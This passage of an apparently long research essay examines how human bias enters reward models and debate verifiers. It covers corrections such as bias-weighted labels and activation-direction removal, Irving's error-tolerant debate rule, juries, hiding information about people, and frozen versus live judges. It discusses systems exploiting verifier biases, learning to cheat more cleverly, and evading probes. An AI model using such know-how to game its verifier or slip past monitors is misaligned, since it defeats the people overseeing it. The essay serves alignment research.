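
$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D_i)}},$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls once $D_i$ passes it. The detector assesses the response that the rater chose rather than the question. In a famous puzzle, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely than the first. A rater who avoids the trap keeps a high weight, even though the question invites the mistake.

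Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with known best answers, inspired by psychologists' work on such biases. They simulated the raters' preferences by pairing each right answer with the answer a biased person would give, and marking the biased one as preferred in three pairs out of four.

A short calculation shows why a fixed $\beta$ must fail on such data. Let $g$ be the right answer's score minus the biased answer's, and let $\beta_u$ and $\beta_b$ be the parameters for ratings that favor the right and the biased answer. The loss on four ratings is

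$$3\log(1+e^{\beta_b g}) + \log(1+e^{-\beta_u g}),$$

and its slope at $g=0$ is $(3\beta_b - \beta_u)/2$. Training therefore scores the right answer higher only if $\beta_u$ is more than three times $\beta_b$. A fixed $\beta$ makes them equal, so the majority wins whatever value the developer picks.

On the larger benchmark, which covers 29 biases, a small Mistral model chose the right answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training against a verifier with a fixed or random $\beta$ lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with the adjusted $\beta$ raised it to 67.6%. When biased ratings outnumbered the others by five to one, the model trained with the adjusted $\beta$ still reached 53.5%. General truthfulness, measured on a separate set of questions, hardly changed.

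The correction works only for biases that the detector recognizes. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the detector identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. A system trained against the corrected verifier can still earn reward by appealing to those four biases, and the covariance condition implies that it would.

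Finding human bias to remove it also requires a model of human bias. The detector predicts where people go wrong, so it models human error more directly than a reward model, which absorbs people's mistakes along with everything else it learns. The danger is limited because the detector sets the weights before the verifier trains, the debaters never receive its output, and the developer can delete it afterward.

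Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about misplaced minus signs still applies to this method. On the larger benchmark, the raw detector rated the unbiased answer as the more biased one for some biases. Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the sign. Without that step, the method would have given extra weight to the ratings it was meant to discount. The researchers also chose $k$ and $\theta$ by checking against right answers, which a developer would not have in alignment research.

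Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the practice by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defense is strong for the Linda problem but weak for choices about a transit system, where no experiment distinguishes mistakes from differences in taste.

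### Correcting a finished verifier

A developer can also edit the trained network instead of changing the labels. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five open reward models and then tried to remove them. Four of the models were near the top of a public ranking, and one was older.

Their method looks for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the bias. To find the direction for hedging, they ran the reward model on answers that began "I'm not entirely sure" and on the same answers without the hedge, averaged the final-layer activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a vector $p$. For any new answer with activations $h$, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

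$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1. If the score is a weighted sum $w\cdot h$, as in the reward models that Revel and colleagues describe, this amounts to replacing the weights $w$ with $w - \alpha(w\cdot p)\,p$. The layers below don't change. The verifier still represents whether an answer hedges, and the score simply stops depending on it along that direction.

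| Bias | What the five reward models did | What the correction achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model preferred long answers, and several newer ones marked down correct answers for being wordy | In the older model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 |
| Hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed doubt | All five penalized doubt less |
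| Position of an answer in a list | Scores shifted with position by 2% to 28% | Variation fell in three of the five |
| Agreement with a user who is wrong | They favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right | Nothing without a loss elsewhere |
| Resemblance to a particular language model's style | Weak correlations, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for single models | Fein and colleagues class it as resistant |

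The newer models' dislike of wordy answers came from earlier attempts to cure the opposite bias, which shows that a correction can overshoot.

The bias toward agreement matters most here because it is also a human weakness, and it was hard to remove. Any change that made a reward model less willing to endorse a user's mistake also made it less willing to endorse a user who was right, or did some other damage. Agreement overlaps with useful signals in the network's activations, so removing it can weaken them too. In the confidence example, suppose the directions for truth and tone have a cosine of 0.5 between them instead of being at right angles. If truth has a weight of 1 and tone a weight of 0.5, removing tone's direction also cuts the weight on truth to 0.75.

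The successful corrections caused only a small measured loss of accuracy. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both with the length correction and with all the corrections together. Fein and colleagues treated any loss under five points as acceptable. Five points is about the whole gap between the top five models in the ranking, so a loss that developers would care about could have counted as acceptable, though the observed loss was only 0.8 points. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

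The right strength of correction can differ between reward models. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and whether it could identify the correct answer. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Qwen-based model. It lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for a Llama-based model trained in much the same way, because that model already responded sensibly to stated confidence. Choosing $\alpha$ properly for each model requires questions with known answers, and most of their tests used such questions.

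These corrections may make a verifier a better or worse model of human judgment, depending on whether people share the bias being removed. Removing a bias that people don't share, such as a preference for answers in the last position, brings the verifier closer to its raters, but removing the penalty for expressing doubt moves it away from them if Hosking and colleagues are right that people also favor assertive text. A developer who wants to protect listeners has to test the same answers on people to find out which biases they share.

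### A verifier that has read little human text

Both corrections start from a language model trained on human writing. A verifier built from other data would contain less human judgment to correct, but it is unclear whether anyone could build a useful one.

People have already taken human judgment out of verifiers in narrow domains. In their 2021 exchange, Garrabrant and Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and programs that learned Go by self-play. Garrabrant thought something similar to self-play might extend to mathematics and to physics in a simulated environment. Shah said he would probably bet against training a system to reason well about science in general this way, because learning to reason from people seemed to him far easier than rediscovering reasoning through something like evolution.

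A debate judge faces a more basic obstacle. The debaters argue in ordinary language, and no one has shown how to teach a verifier what the words mean without a great deal of human text. A more modest option is to filter evidence of how people judge arguments out of the pretraining data. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting held by FAR.AI, mentions safeguards built by filtering pretraining data. But removing text on a dangerous subject is a different task from removing evidence of how people judge arguments, which is spread through almost everything people write. Christian and colleagues found that inherited values survive tens of thousands of comparisons, which suggests that filtering would be worth the trouble if it were possible.

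A proof checker is a small program that needs no human text, so it could judge debaters who argue in formal proofs. But someone must first translate the question into formal terms, and that person's judgment of whether the translation is faithful becomes the weak point.

### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

Irving, lead author on the 2018 debate proposal, suggested in 2025 that the rules of the debate game could compensate for some human error. The result would still depend on human judgment, but less on any single judgment.

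He considers a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. When they reach a small enough question, a person answers it. The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, and whenever a person answers one of them in the debate, he may replace the answer with anything he likes.

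Suppose $\mu$ covers 10,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If a false statement looks true only because people answer ten or fewer questions wrongly, Bob can correct those answers and win. But he can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice loses with a true statement that rests on a single human answer. She can still win if 21 separate answers each support her and the majority decides, because at least 11 will remain. Irving's general result is that, if both players have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that withstands errors on any $\varepsilon$-fraction of questions, so she loses with true claims that have too little support.

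A learned verifier could replace the person under the same rule. If people are wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of questions and the verifier disagrees with them on a fraction $\varepsilon_2$, the verifier is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$, so Bob's allowance has to be at least $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$.

Irving points out that the choice of $\mu$ is critical. It could describe the questions people ordinarily get or the questions trained debaters put to them, and these may have little in common. Debaters might steer toward strange questions that together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary ones. People could then answer nearly every ordinary question correctly and still be wrong about everything the debate asks. If the rule measures Bob's allowance against ordinary questions, he could overwrite all the strange answers, and Alice could prove nothing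 with them. If it measures the allowance against the debaters' questions, he can overwrite only a few answers, while people may be wrong about most. Developers can observe the debaters' distribution by reading what the debaters ask, but they can't observe how often people are wrong on it.

The set of questions that Bob picks is also far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy, afresh each time, whether to reject a given question. One can then sample questions from $\mu$ to check that the copy doesn't reject too often. The copy must have worked out its whole strategy in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to relax this requirement.

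The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that nobody could verify $\varepsilon$ by experiment, because many of the questions we would want people to answer have no known answers to check theirs against. He also offered an analogy in which an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop takes the place of the people, and the debate concerns one program. Bob can overwrite every answer that bears on that program, since they cover a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs. Alice can then win only if she can prove the answer without the oracle, which makes the oracle useless. Dai wasn't sure how well the analogy fits, and it assumes that Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the question. But it raises doubt about whether hard questions usually have arguments with so much redundancy.

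Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could answer some questions better, and that comparing their answers with ordinary ones would give some idea of $\varepsilon$. He added that developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on useful work and then lower it a little. He admitted that this bases $\varepsilon$ on usefulness rather than safety.

Even a well-chosen $\varepsilon$ covers only rare errors. In the confidence example, people accept 38% of false claims made in a confident tone. If Bob could overwrite 38% of answers, he could defeat almost any argument. The protocol therefore works for scattered mistakes but not for a general bias toward a style of speaking, and training against a verifier is most likely to find that kind of bias.

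### Better human input in place of less

Some researchers would rather improve human judgment than remove it. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgments enter at every stage of training, and that the central challenge is to keep them reliable as AI systems move beyond what people can check unaided. They list five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and limited expertise. A single learned verifier handles plural and contested values badly, because it predicts an average rater and loses the disagreement among raters.

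Juries are one way to keep the disagreement. ICML's *Alignment is social*, a conference talk abstract, proposes jury procedures, among other things, arguing that human societies align people through shared processes of judging behavior rather than by giving them all the same preferences. A group can discuss a case, and its members can know different things.

Taking a majority vote among enough independent judges removes errors that each judge makes less than half the time, but it amplifies errors that each makes more than half the time. In the confidence example, one person accepts a false plain claim 18% of the time and a false confident one 38% of the time. If 11 people vote independently, the majority accepts the plain claim about 0.7% of the time and the confident one about 20%. Both rates are lower than one person's, but sounding confident still raises the acceptance rate by 19 percentage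 points, compared with 20 for a single judge. With 101 people, the majority accepts either claim less than 1% of the time, so confidence makes almost no difference. Rushed raters, however, each accept a false confident claim 52.5% of the time, and a majority of 101 of them accepts it about 69% of the time.

A jury therefore helps most when its members are swayed by different things. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a related problem with debate, which it says has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Jurors are also expensive. Training a reward model on jury verdicts saves money, but the model returns one number for the whole jury. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion helped mixed panels but not panels of identical model copies.

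### Hiding people from the debaters

The remaining option is to restrict the system being trained, with word limits and penalties on agreement. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

A more radical idea is to restrict what the system knows. Christiano's 2021 post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers how to stop a system from becoming a human simulator, which he calls the instrumental policy. If the system knew too little about people or its own training to predict what a person would say, it might have to answer honestly.

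Christiano then argued against the idea. Hiding all information about people would solve part of the problem, because the system could not reuse a ready-made model of them. But almost any realistic environment contains things people made, which reveal the concepts that come naturally to them. The system would use this information to learn something between answering honestly and predicting human answers. Training also reveals information about people, because the system has to connect its own picture of the world to theirs to answer the questions at all, and the answers are enough for it to work out what they believe. He compared the plan to security through obscurity, since it relies on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people well, and said he might return to hiding information if those failed.

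One commenter suggested training the system so that a second network, the adversary, could not extract facts about people from the system's internal states. Mutual information can measure how well this works when the hidden fact varies at random. But human nature doesn't vary between training runs, so the adversary could learn the facts itself instead of extracting them. Limiting its time or computing power prevents that, but the system might then encode the facts in a form that a weak adversary can't read.

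Hiding information has a further weakness for debaters. The lone speaker in the confidence example can become more persuasive without any knowledge of people, because it can learn what works from the verifier's scores even if the pretraining data left it out. Hiding information could prevent the kind of generalization that Sheshadri and colleagues found, in which a model uses what it has read about its verifier's biases to adopt habits that were never rewarded.

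### Distance from people against oversight

Garrabrant and Shah's exchange applies to all these methods, because it concerns what developers give up when the methods succeed. Garrabrant thought it plausible that aligning a very capable system that only does physics is much easier than aligning one that models people. With twenty years of effort, he said, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it is modeling people legitimately or in order to manipulate them. He therefore thought developers should forbid all modeling of people, because violations would be easier to see.

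Shah at first thought that the task determines how much a system models people, and that the source of its feedback matters much less. People could therefore train a physics system with their feedback without teaching it much about themselves. Garrabrant answered that feedback on reasoning differs from feedback on results. Nobody has a standard for good reasoning that is independent of people, so a system whose reasoning people grade learns a lot about them, even if its subject is physics. Shah accepted this and guessed, with a number he said he had made up, that such feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, and add perhaps 1% to that in a sales or marketing system.

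Debate gives feedback on a system's reasoning. A developer can remove most of the human model from it by having the judge look only at outcomes, but then people can no longer supervise how the system argues. Shah and his interlocutor agreed that this version would lose the point of debate, and Shah compared it to AlphaZero. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may also reason in ways that people can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when a prover trained on the answer key alone became unintelligible.

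They disagreed mainly about which risk to accept. Shah thought a system without human models would be safer when somewhat more capable than humans but more frightening when far more capable, because it might learn about people quickly once it had a reason to. He rated the approach with human oversight at least a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant agreed that his own path would probably fail, but said that the two risks differ in kind, that he was satisfied with neither, and that researchers had neglected his.

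### A frozen copy or a live judge

The exchange didn't consider debates judged by a learned verifier, which supplies human feedback on reasoning while keeping people out of the training loop. A system in training can query the verifier almost without limit, which tends to make it more dangerous than a live judge, but its testers can do the same, which tends to make it safer. Whether it is more dangerous overall depends on which effect is larger.

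The first property makes weaknesses much easier to find. Suppose the lone speaker sounds confident once in 100 claims. A live judge gives one noisy verdict at a time, so it takes roughly 25 confident false claims to see that confidence raises approval from 18% to 38%. Collecting them takes about 2,500 verdicts, or 42 hours of work at a minute each. A frozen reward model returns its predicted approval with no noise, so a single confident claim reveals the advantage, after about 100 queries. For a trick that appears once in a million answers, the live judge would need 25 million verdicts, about 200 years of full-time work, and this slowness protects people from such tricks. The reward model needs a million queries, an ordinary amount for training.

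A live judge can also notice a pattern and grow suspicious, which may explain why participants who spotted the manipulation in Liu and colleagues' debates resisted it. A frozen network keeps making the same mistake. Developers can retrain it on the latest tricks, but Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest that the tricks that still fool it after retraining are more likely to work on people.

Developers can examine a frozen verifier in ways that no person would tolerate. Before training, they can run a million queries, list the answers that score far above their worth, and show only those to a small group of people. They can score one false claim in a hundred different tones. They can remove a direction from the network, as Fein and colleagues did. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* mentions that models learn to evade probes, but a verifier can't learn this once its training stops, whereas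 a debater still can. Developers can't do any of this with a live judge, whose errors are no less systematic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases cause systematic errors under oversight methods like debate. They also found reason to doubt earlier work that seemed to show a benefit from one simple protocol.

A frozen model of human judgment helps only if developers use its advantages before training starts and keep it private afterward. If the model is accurate, anyone who wants to persuade people can practice on it, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that selecting replies with such a model is enough to shift opinions. Human reviewers also become less useful as a final check, as Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument predicts. Reviewers whose ratings never entered the training data restore part of that usefulness, but only to the extent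 that their mistakes differ from those of the original raters.
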